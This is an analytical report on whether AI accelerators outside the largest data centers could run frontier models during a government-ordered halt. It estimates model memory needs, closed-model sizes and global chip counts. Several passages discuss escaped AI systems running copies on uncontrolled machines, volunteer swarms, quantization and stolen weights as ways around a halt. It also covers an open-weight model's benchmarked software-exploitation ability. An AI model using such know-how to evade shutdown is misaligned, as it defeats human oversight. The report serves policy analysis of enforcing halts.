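# Could scattered GPU capacity run frontier-scale AI models during a halt?

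## What is a halt, and what hardware would it leave running?

A halt is an order or agreement to stop running some or all advanced AI models. Enforcement would begin at the largest data centers, which hold most of the world's AI accelerators (the specialized chips, usually graphics processors or GPUs, that run such models). But a trained model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, fit on a disk or two, and copies may exist far from the sites that stop. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them, some companies license weights to customers for private use, and thieves may have taken others. Small clouds, rental services, universities, offices and homes would also still have a great many accelerators. The question is whether someone with a copy of the weights could use that hardware to run the most capable models, and how fast and in how many copies, or could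 run only smaller ones.

### How far the order reaches

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a halt. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

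The scope of such an order is less clear, and *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the current proposals for this. A strong AI system runs across many machines, so it has no single off switch, as *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) notes of the companies' own emergency shutdown systems. It is also unclear how long a halt would last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a worldwide stop to frontier development, distinguishes a short emergency pause after a disaster from a moratorium that lasts for years. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the pause gives governments time to set up the moratorium. A pause of a few weeks would probably reach only sites that officials can already find.

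How much hardware stays on depends mostly on how far the order reaches. Three cases cover the range:

- Case A: only the hyperscalers and the leading AI labs stop. The hyperscalers are the five largest owners of AI compute, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which held 71% of the compute that the research group Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. Every other cloud company keeps running, including some very large ones.
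- Case B: every large site stops, whoever owns it. Small clusters and private machines remain.
- Case C: only private machines are left, such as office and university servers, workstations and gaming computers.

Stopping the labs and stopping the hyperscalers would have largely the same effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies they rent from. CoreWeave is an exception because it is not a hyperscaler. In case A, OpenAI would stop using the servers it rents from CoreWeave, and CoreWeave could rent them to someone else.

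The broad count of chips includes every AI accelerator that the five hyperscalers do not own. It roughly matches case A but is slightly too high, because it includes the chips of a lab such as xAI, which has owned most of its own compute. The narrow count also excludes the large sites of other cloud companies, AI companies and states, and it matches case B. Case C involves less hardware than either count.

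The cases also range from easy to hard for the government ordering the halt, and the weakest hardware is the hardest to switch off. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down an AI system confined to data centers is technically fairly straightforward. They doubt that anyone could shut down one that has spread widely over personal computers, and the measures they list for further research include cutting parts of the electrical grid.

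### Stopping training and stopping inference

Training produces a model's weights, and inference uses those weights to produce output. Barnett and colleagues treat the abilities to restrict training, inference, and post-training (the further tuning of a finished model) as separate. A halt on training alone would leave much of the industry working. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and development.

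MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify this because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored sites. Existing models could mostly stay in use. But Scher and colleagues concede that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, controls would have to extend to inference and become more invasive.

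That applies here because the weights already exist. Running a copy takes enough memory to hold the weights and links fast enough to use them, and for many models one server supplies both. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that the sites that can run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that can produce it. On their ladder of responses to an AI system that has escaped control, shutdown by the developer fails when copies already run on machines the developer does not control.

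### How a model produces text

To run inference, the operator first copies the model's weights from disk into the accelerator's memory, where they stay for as long as the model runs. Software then splits the user's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the two phases that follow. In prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens together, and its computing power usually limits the speed. In decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step, the accelerator stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache, which grows in proportion to the combined length of the prompt and answer.

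Decoding makes poor use of the chip. For each new token the accelerator has to read the weights through again, yet it performs only about two arithmetic operations with each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for a simple model on one device, with short conversations:

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

Here N is the number of parameters (weights), p the bytes each one occupies, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of conversations the device handles at once, and C its arithmetic operations per second. The first term is reading time and the second is computing time. The two overlap, so the longer one sets the total time.

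A model of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, so reading the whole model takes 4.8 milliseconds. The H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic for one token of one conversation takes under 0.02 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time while data arrives from memory.

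Measured speeds differ from the formula in a way that favors cheap hardware. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a single user. Nvidia's low-end L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth of 300 gigabytes a second, while the H100 reached only 27% of its own. The H100 has eleven times the L4's peak bandwidth but ran a little under four times as fast. The result may not hold for large models with many users, which is how commercial services run.

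Those services use the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means producing the next token for many conversations in one pass over the weights. In Erdil's formula the two terms balance at b = pC / 2B, which is about 300 conversations for the H100 above. Up to that point, extra users add almost no time to each pass. In practice the limit is lower, because users share the weights but each has a separate KV cache, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, and reading many long caches also takes time. Software from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, currently serves 64 requests on each GPU at about 250 tokens per second per user. One complete loaded copy of a model, called a replica, can therefore do the work of dozens or hundreds of simultaneous assistants.

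Two design choices change how much memory a replica needs. The first is the mixture of experts. Such a model stores many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. When serving a single user, a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, reads only a twentieth of its weights at each step, so it decodes about as fast as a much smaller model. But all trillion parameters must be accessible, because the router may pick any expert. Batching reduces the saving, since different conversations use different experts.

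The other choice is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Using fewer bits also shortens the time needed to read the weights, but the model loses some accuracy.

An operator who still lacks enough accelerator memory can offload part of the model to ordinary memory or disk, but the model then runs more slowly. In a rough comparison by Ma and Patterson, one stack of the high-bandwidth memory used on accelerators delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, compared with 51 for one module of ordinary server memory and 4 for a flash card.

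### Links between devices

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators split them across several, which makes the links between them important. The basic unit is the node, a server that often has eight accelerators. NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total.

GPUs inside a node exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its speed on current chips as 900 gigabytes a second in each direction per GPU. Some newer systems extend NVLink to all 72 GPUs in a rack. Traffic to other servers in the same building goes through a network card at 100 gigabytes a second. The internet is far slower: links between regions can carry as little as hundreds of megabytes a second, according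 to *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), and a 100-megabit home line carries 12.5 megabytes a second. Delay also rises, from microseconds inside a node to milliseconds between cities. Ma and Patterson argue that delay matters more than bandwidth for decoding, because the devices exchange small messages very often.

How often GPUs must exchange data depends on how the operator divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across GPUs, which have to combine their partial results several times in every layer (a large model has dozens of layers). Alibaba's *RTP-LLM* (2026) calls NVLink-class links essential for tensor parallelism. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. Each mixture-of-experts layer then needs two exchanges in which any GPU may send to any other, one to deliver tokens to their experts and one to return the results. Pipeline parallelism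 gives each machine a run of consecutive layers, and each machine passes only its finished output to the next, a transfer called a hop. A pipeline sends much less data, so it is the natural choice over slow links, but it doesn't speed up a single answer because each token has to pass through every machine in turn.

### Who owns the remaining hardware

Three kinds of supplier could offer accelerators after the largest sites stop. One is the neocloud, a newer type of cloud company that mainly rents out AI accelerators. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave is the largest, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are among the other major ones, and there are at least dozens of smaller ones. The smallest own a few racks. Neoclouds often have the same equipment as hyperscalers, with complete nodes and fast networks, so the main difference between a large neocloud and the sites that stop in case A is who owns it.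 In case B, only the small neoclouds are left.

A GPU marketplace rents out accelerators that belong to many other parties, from professional data centers to people with a spare gaming computer. The machines are in different places with no fast network between them, so a renter can get a good single node more easily than a good cluster. If the marketplace closed, the owners would still have their machines.

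In a swarm, independently owned machines run one model together over the internet, usually as a pipeline. Petals pioneered this approach, with volunteers each holding some layers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Parallax, built by Tong and colleagues, assigns layers according to each machine's memory, speed and connections. It favors pipelines with few stages because sending data between machines can take longer than the computing. Because a swarm needs no data center, it is the only one of these arrangements that could pool hardware in case C.

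### Four tests

For any model and any of these suppliers, whether the remaining hardware is enough comes down to four tests.

1. Does the model fit? The weights and at least one KV cache have to go into the memory that the machines have between them.
2. Is it fast enough? A person reading along is content with a few tokens a second. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, which takes over an hour at 5 tokens a second and a little over three minutes at 100.
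3. How many replicas are possible? The total number of chips says little about this, because the chips have to sit in groups with enough memory and good enough links to hold a whole model.
4. Does that number matter? Barnett and colleagues give two reasons to restrict inference, misuse by people and uncontrolled automation of AI research. For misuse a single replica could be one too many, if the model can explain how to make a weapon. Automated research on a scale that rivals a leading lab would probably take thousands.

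## Which powerful models could be run, and how much memory do they need?

Anyone can download an open-weight model before a halt begins. But the strongest models are closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and mostly sell only access to the models. Apart from a few licensed copies, these models could run on other hardware only if someone leaked or stole the weights.

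### How far behind are open-weight models?

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, has been the strongest model that anyone can download since November 4, 2026. The lab's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of July's Kimi K3 with far more post-training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the best closed models as of December 3.

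Raschka used the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scores 337, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. The first closed model on the market to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The lag has grown by 29 days since then and will keep growing by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By the same measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

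A single index does not show how much a model's performance varies between tasks. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports Moonshot's benchmark results. On a test of coding agents working in a terminal, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On a scientific version of that test, it scores 38.1%, far behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in users' real work sessions, K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model but 13th overall.

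Raschka counts only released models, and the labs have stronger ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2. The lag behind the labs' internal models is probably longer than 93 days.

The gap between open and closed models also changes over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compares open and closed models within each. The gap opens when a frontier lab makes a breakthrough and narrows as other labs work out how to copy the breakthrough. With each new era, the time open models took to match the first closed model fell by about half. The size of the gap at the start of a halt would therefore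 depend partly on whether a closed lab had just made a breakthrough.

### Hacking ability

A model three months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The clearest evidence is a test Moonshot ran before publishing K3.1 Pro to measure how well the model could attack software (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the compiled program, with the usual defenses switched on. To pass, it has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. The targets include the Linux kernel.

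Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of these tasks, and an early version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model, and it traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed both for the public version, which still solves 81%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scores 85.7% on the same test, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

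The speed at which open-weight models have improved at hacking matters as much as their current ability. In July, K3 scored 32.2% overall for cyberattack ability in a British-American study, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The study used a different test from Moonshot's, so the scores are not directly comparable. But an official could reasonably have treated open-weight models as a minor hacking risk in July, and by November that was no longer reasonable.

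Moonshot defends the release by arguing that defenders can use K3.1 Pro too, and that it does not extend what attackers can do because it is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This argument is weaker in a halt, because if the order switched off the closed models, defenders would lose their best tools while attackers could keep using the open-weight ones. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Anyone with the weights can also train them further, which might restore some of the skill that Moonshot removed.

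### The memory sum for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to the model card on Dell's *Kimi K3* page. Each layer but one contains 896 experts, and the router picks 16 of them for each token. K3.1 Pro has the same total and active parameter counts.

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot instead stores most of them at 4 bits. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 4 bits gives 1.4 terabytes, which is the figure that 问舟 quotes, but the files that users download for K3 come to 1.56 terabytes. A breakdown by the chipmaker AMD (2026), worked out from the files themselves, accounts for the difference:

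- The experts that the router chooses among have 2.72 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1,361 GB.
- Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, which is too few to cover both very small and very large weights. The number format, MXFP4, therefore gives each group of 32 weights a common scaling factor. At one byte per group, the scaling factors add 85 GB.
- The remaining 57 billion parameters are mainly attention weights, embeddings and the shared experts that process every token. Moonshot left these at 16 bits, so they take up 114 GB.

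The total is 1,561 GB, or an average of 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot replaced some attention layers with a sparser kind in K3.1 Pro, but attention accounts for less than 5% of K3's file, so the newer model should be almost exactly the same size.

The loaded model is slightly larger than the file. AMD split K3 over eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, which requires every GPU to keep its own copy of some small parts. Each GPU held 205 GB of weights, for a total of 1,640 GB.

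### Memory for conversations

The KV cache comes on top of the weights, and K3's design keeps it small. In 69 of the 93 layers, the model summarizes everything it has read in a state of fixed size. Only the other 24 store something for every token: 576 numbers per layer. At one byte per number, the cache for a conversation of n tokens is:

cache = n × 24 × 576 bytes ≈ n × 13.8 kilobytes

The cache for K3's longest possible conversation, just over a million tokens, takes up 14.5 GB, or 29 GB if stored at 16 bits. If all 93 layers kept a cache of this kind, the total would be almost four times as large.

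AMD's MI355X has 288 GiB of memory (about 309 GB). After loading the weights, each GPU in AMD's setup has 104 GB left. Every GPU stores a full copy of the cache, so the setup can hold only as much cache as fits on one GPU. At one byte per number, that is enough for about seven conversations of a million tokens, or about 70 of 100,000 tokens. The real numbers are somewhat lower because the software also needs working memory. The weights take up by far the most memory, and an operator who can load K3 on such a machine can serve dozens of ordinary conversations at once.

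### Which devices can hold which models

vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide, written for users of a popular program for running models, puts the minimum at eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs or eight AMD MI355X or MI350X, and recommends several servers for commercial traffic. NVIDIA (2026) also tested K3 on eight GB300s.

The table compares K3 with three smaller open-weight models. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Hugging Face's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* page lists MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1.02 trillion (42 billion active) and the smaller MiMo-V2.5 at 310 billion (15 billion active). The table gives the number of devices needed to hold one replica, assuming operators store the smaller models at K3's average of 4.5 bits per parameter and leave a tenth of the memory free for the cache and software. It covers only memory, so a group of devices that can hold a model may still run it very slowly.

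| Hardware | Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro (1,561 GB) | Amazon Ergo (about 620 GB) | MiMo-V2.5-Pro (about 575 GB) | MiMo-V2.5 (about 175 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer card, 24 GB | 73 | 29 | 27 | 9 |
| Consumer card, 32 GB | 55 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| H100, 80 GB | 22 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B200, 180 GB | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B300, 288 GB | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Node of eight H100s, 640 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Node of eight B200s, 1,440 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
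| Node of eight B300s, 2,304 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best open-weight model fits on a single server only if the server is from the newest generation. A B200 node has slightly too little memory, and H100s, which are older and very common, would need to be used in three nodes connected by a fast network. One B200 node is enough for models of about a trillion parameters.

People often miscalculate how many GPUs a model needs. In a user discussion on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page, the publisher of a hardware guide maintained that eight H100s could run the model, until another user pointed out that they have only 640 GB of memory in total. The corrected figure was 21 or 22 H100s, which would cost $550,000 to $660,000 new. One participant instead recommended 16 of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, for about $100,000 including the network, but had not yet run K3 on them.

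### Why further quantization saves little

Quantization is the usual way to fit a large model onto less hardware, but Moonshot has already made most of that memory saving with K3. It trained the model with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward (quantization-aware training), so that the model learned to work with the rounding errors. Converting K3 to another 4-bit format leaves its size about the same.

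Compressing the 114 GB that Moonshot left at 16 bits would save little more memory. The version on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* page stores attention weights at 8 bits, which saves about 36 GB, or 2% of the total. Even storing all 114 GB at 4 bits would save only about 5%. Smaller attention weights improve speed more than they reduce memory, because every token uses the attention weights but only 16 of the 896 experts in each layer.

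To save a lot of memory, an operator would have to cut the experts below 4 bits. The volunteer group QuantTrio has done this with *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores them at 2.5 bits. That reduces the weights to a little under 1 terabyte, so the model fits on one node of eight H200s (141 GB each) with room for about 700,000 tokens of conversation. During a halt, one server of the previous generation could then run a model that otherwise needs two.

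How much ability K3 loses at 2.5 bits is much less certain, but there are reasons to expect a noticeable loss. At 2.5 bits, a weight can take fewer than six different values on average, down from 16, and Moonshot trained the model to tolerate only rounding to 16 values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that language models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If K3 stores knowledge that densely, 2.5-bit weights may not have room for all of it, and obscure facts would probably be lost first. Its skill at programming or hacking may not suffer as much, so a compressed copy could still be dangerous.

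### How large are the closed models?

Developers of closed models do not publish how large the models are, so the memory a stolen copy would need has to be inferred. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss falls as models get larger, but it also falls with better data and algorithms, so it does not reveal a model's size.

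Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed more, according to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, whom IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes. That gives a rough ceiling, because training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text:

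training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Such a model could have at most about 560 billion active parameters if Anthropic trained it on 30 trillion tokens, or about 170 billion if Anthropic used 100 trillion. But memory depends on total parameters, and the ratio of total to active parameters varies greatly between models. K3 has 27 times as many total parameters as active ones. At that ratio, a model with 560 billion active parameters would have 15 trillion in total. At a ratio of eight, it would have 4.5 trillion.

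One forecaster's revision shows how rough such estimates are. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, cut a guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion because of the disclosure. Nesov assumes eight total parameters for each active one, so the estimated total falls from 5.2 trillion to 3.6 trillion. Nesov also thinks Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train, which would put them above this ceiling.

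Other researchers estimate size from a model's behavior. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, reasoning that a model has to store such facts rather than work them out. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, the score tracked the number of parameters closely. For mixture-of-experts models, it tracked total parameters better than active ones, which makes the method useful for estimating memory. But the margin of error is about a factor of three in either direction, and a model that refuses to answer will look smaller than it is. Several closed models appeared to be larger than the largest open-weight model of the time, which had 1.6 trillion parameters.

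*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how accurately models continue famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and used the results to estimate the models' minimum sizes. Some developers' models grew a great deal between generations, while others seemed to stay under a fixed limit. A third method, from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), relies partly on how long a model takes to begin its answer. Its size estimates were off by up to 53% for open-weight models with more than 3 billion parameters.

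Press figures are even less reliable. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* repeats a rumor that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters and an estimate that Mythos 5 has 8 trillion. It also attributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI, although Anthropic makes that model.

Even at the high figures, a small cloud company could have enough memory to hold a closed model. At K3's 4.5 bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes and fit on three B300 nodes. At 8 bits, it would need five nodes. A single rack of 72 such GPUs has over 20 terabytes. For closed models, getting the weights is probably harder than finding enough memory for them. A thief would also need software that can run the model. If the model's design is unpublished, the thief may have to steal that software too or rebuild it.

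## How many AI chips are outside the largest data centers?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with about as much computing power as 20 million H100s. The five hyperscalers owned roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, and everyone else owned about 6 million. Other large owners held most of that 6 million, leaving between 0.3 and 2 million, mostly in small clusters. These figures exclude gaming computers and other consumer machines.

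### The broad count

The hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a halt that covered only them would have reached a growing share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The broad count is the remaining 29%, or about 5.8 million.

A range of 4.5 to 7 million is safer than a single figure for the broad count. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters span a factor of about two. Some of those errors cancel out in the total. But the broad count is the world total minus the hyperscalers' holdings, so any error in those holdings changes it by the same amount. If the hyperscalers' true share were 66% or 76%, the broad count would be 6.8 or 4.8 million. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026)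 found an error of about this size in its own data. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of unnamed owners, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The 20 million figure includes this correction.

Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If operators take three months to install a chip, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then, or about 12 million if they take six months. Applying the same 29% share lowers the broad count to 4.6 or 3.5 million. Operators have since had time to install those chips, but the newest purchases are always still waiting to be installed, and they make up a large part of the stock because the market is growing so fast.

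The stock is now much bigger. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 52 million at the end of 2026, and the broad count would reach about 15 million if the ownership shares have not changed. Projecting from yearly additions gives nearly the same total. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Epoch AI finds that additions grow about 2.5-fold a year, which would add about 33 million in 2026 and bring the total to about 53 million.

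The shares may well have changed since then, and the evidence on how is mixed. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. But shipments of Google's own chips, called TPUs, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs for itself, and Epoch AI expected it to end up with 10% to 20% of 2026 production. The broad count includes Anthropic's TPUs and xAI's chips, even though an order that stopped the leading labs would also stop them from using these chips.

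### How Epoch AI works out who owns the chips

Chipmakers don't publish who buys their chips. For Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI estimates the number sold from reported revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Financial analysts estimate that through 2024, about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue came from Microsoft, 11% from Meta, and 8% each from Amazon and Google.

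The researchers check these shares against what the companies spend on equipment and buildings. A constant 11% for Meta would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending fell in 2025, in the middle of an AI building boom. They therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. They also allow for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they get per dollar, compared with the market average, is:

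(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests. Among custom chips, all TPUs sold through 2025 count as Google's, all Trainium chips as Amazon's, and all Huawei chips as Chinese.

This method identifies who buys the chips, but a government ordering a halt would need to know who can switch them off. The buyer, the user and the owner of the building are often different companies. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site. SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and resells it, so the broad count includes chips that a hyperscaler's customers already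 use.

The world total includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them, but the sales records put them in the wrong place. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One half of the estimate scales up known cases of diverted chips, on the guess that about a quarter of all smuggling is discovered. The other half multiplies the number of sellers in China by their typical sales. Trade statistics offer some support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports.

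The total also leaves out unsold chips. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of about 700,000 unsold H200s at the start of 2026. The data cover only the largest designers' main AI chips, and for Nvidia they begin in 2022. They exclude smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, and probably cheap server cards such as Nvidia's L4. Most of the missing chips do not belong to hyperscalers, so leaving them out probably makes the broad count too low.

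### From the broad count to the narrow count

The narrow count excludes every large site, whoever owns it. The first few subtractions are based on data, but the last is based mostly on judgment.

| Step | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Broad count | 5.8 million | Sales and ownership data |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases | −1.16 million | Data for the amount; judgment that large sites hold most of it |
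| Chips smuggled to China | −0.66 million | Model with a wide range; judgment about the sites |
| CoreWeave | −0.85 million | Company filings |
| xAI | −0.55 million | Capacity of its data centers |
| Tesla | −0.12 million | Company statement |
| Left with unnamed owners | about 2.5 million | Remainder |
| Other large neoclouds, state-backed projects, national laboratories | −1.2 to −2.2 million | Judgment |

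CoreWeave's figure is the most reliable. The company reports that its data centers could supply 850 megawatts to equipment at the end of 2025. An H100 with its share of the server and network uses about 1.5 kilowatts, and newer chips use more. From this, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100-equivalents, and had another 79,000 GPUs waiting for power. As a check, the same fleet at normal rental prices would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

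It is clearer how many AI chips China has than where they are. The figure for legal purchases is an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Weekly* (2026). Legal and smuggled chips together come to about 9% of the world total, close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a higher figure, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, but it includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, so using it here would subtract some chips twice.

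No public breakdown shows which Chinese companies own the chips. Subtracting all the legal purchases assumes that small Chinese clusters hold few legally purchased chips, which is plausible because companies like Alibaba and ByteDance spend so heavily on data centers. The assumption is weaker for smuggled chips, because one seller described orders of 200 or 300 at a time and many others dealt in dozens a month. A good part of the smuggled stock is therefore probably in small clusters that no government has on a list, and the narrow count should include those chips.

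The hardest step is dividing up the 2.5 million H100-equivalents that belong to unnamed owners. Nvidia says that "sovereign AI", meaning projects that foreign governments support, made up 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI puts 7% to 8% of Nvidia's chips in the first three quarters of that year at just over 500,000 H100-equivalents, so 15% over the full year would be roughly 1.4 million. Companies own most of these projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds. CoreWeave cites an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe put together, so those 15 would have at most about 0.8 million H100-equivalents combined.

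These two groups probably overlap heavily, and some sovereign projects may be small, so it is reasonable to subtract only about half of the 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the groups didn't overlap at all, they would hold 2.2 million, leaving less than 0.3 million for everyone else. National laboratories make little difference to this estimate. Their best-known purchase in the data is AMD's MI300A, a chip mainly for scientific computing, and Epoch AI counts about 57,000 sales of it in the first nine months of 2024.

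Public lists of clusters don't show who owns most of the 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks 460,904 Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, in use in July 2026. Removing the listed clusters of xAI, Tesla, Meta and CoreWeave leaves about 104,000, including 24,000 at the neocloud Voltage Park and 23,536 in JUPITER, a German supercomputer. The index also lists about 120,000 GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation, worth about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even if no hyperscaler owned any of the Blackwell GPUs, they and the remaining Hoppers would make up only a sixth of the 2.5 million. The rest could belong to many small companies or to a few large ones that publish little.

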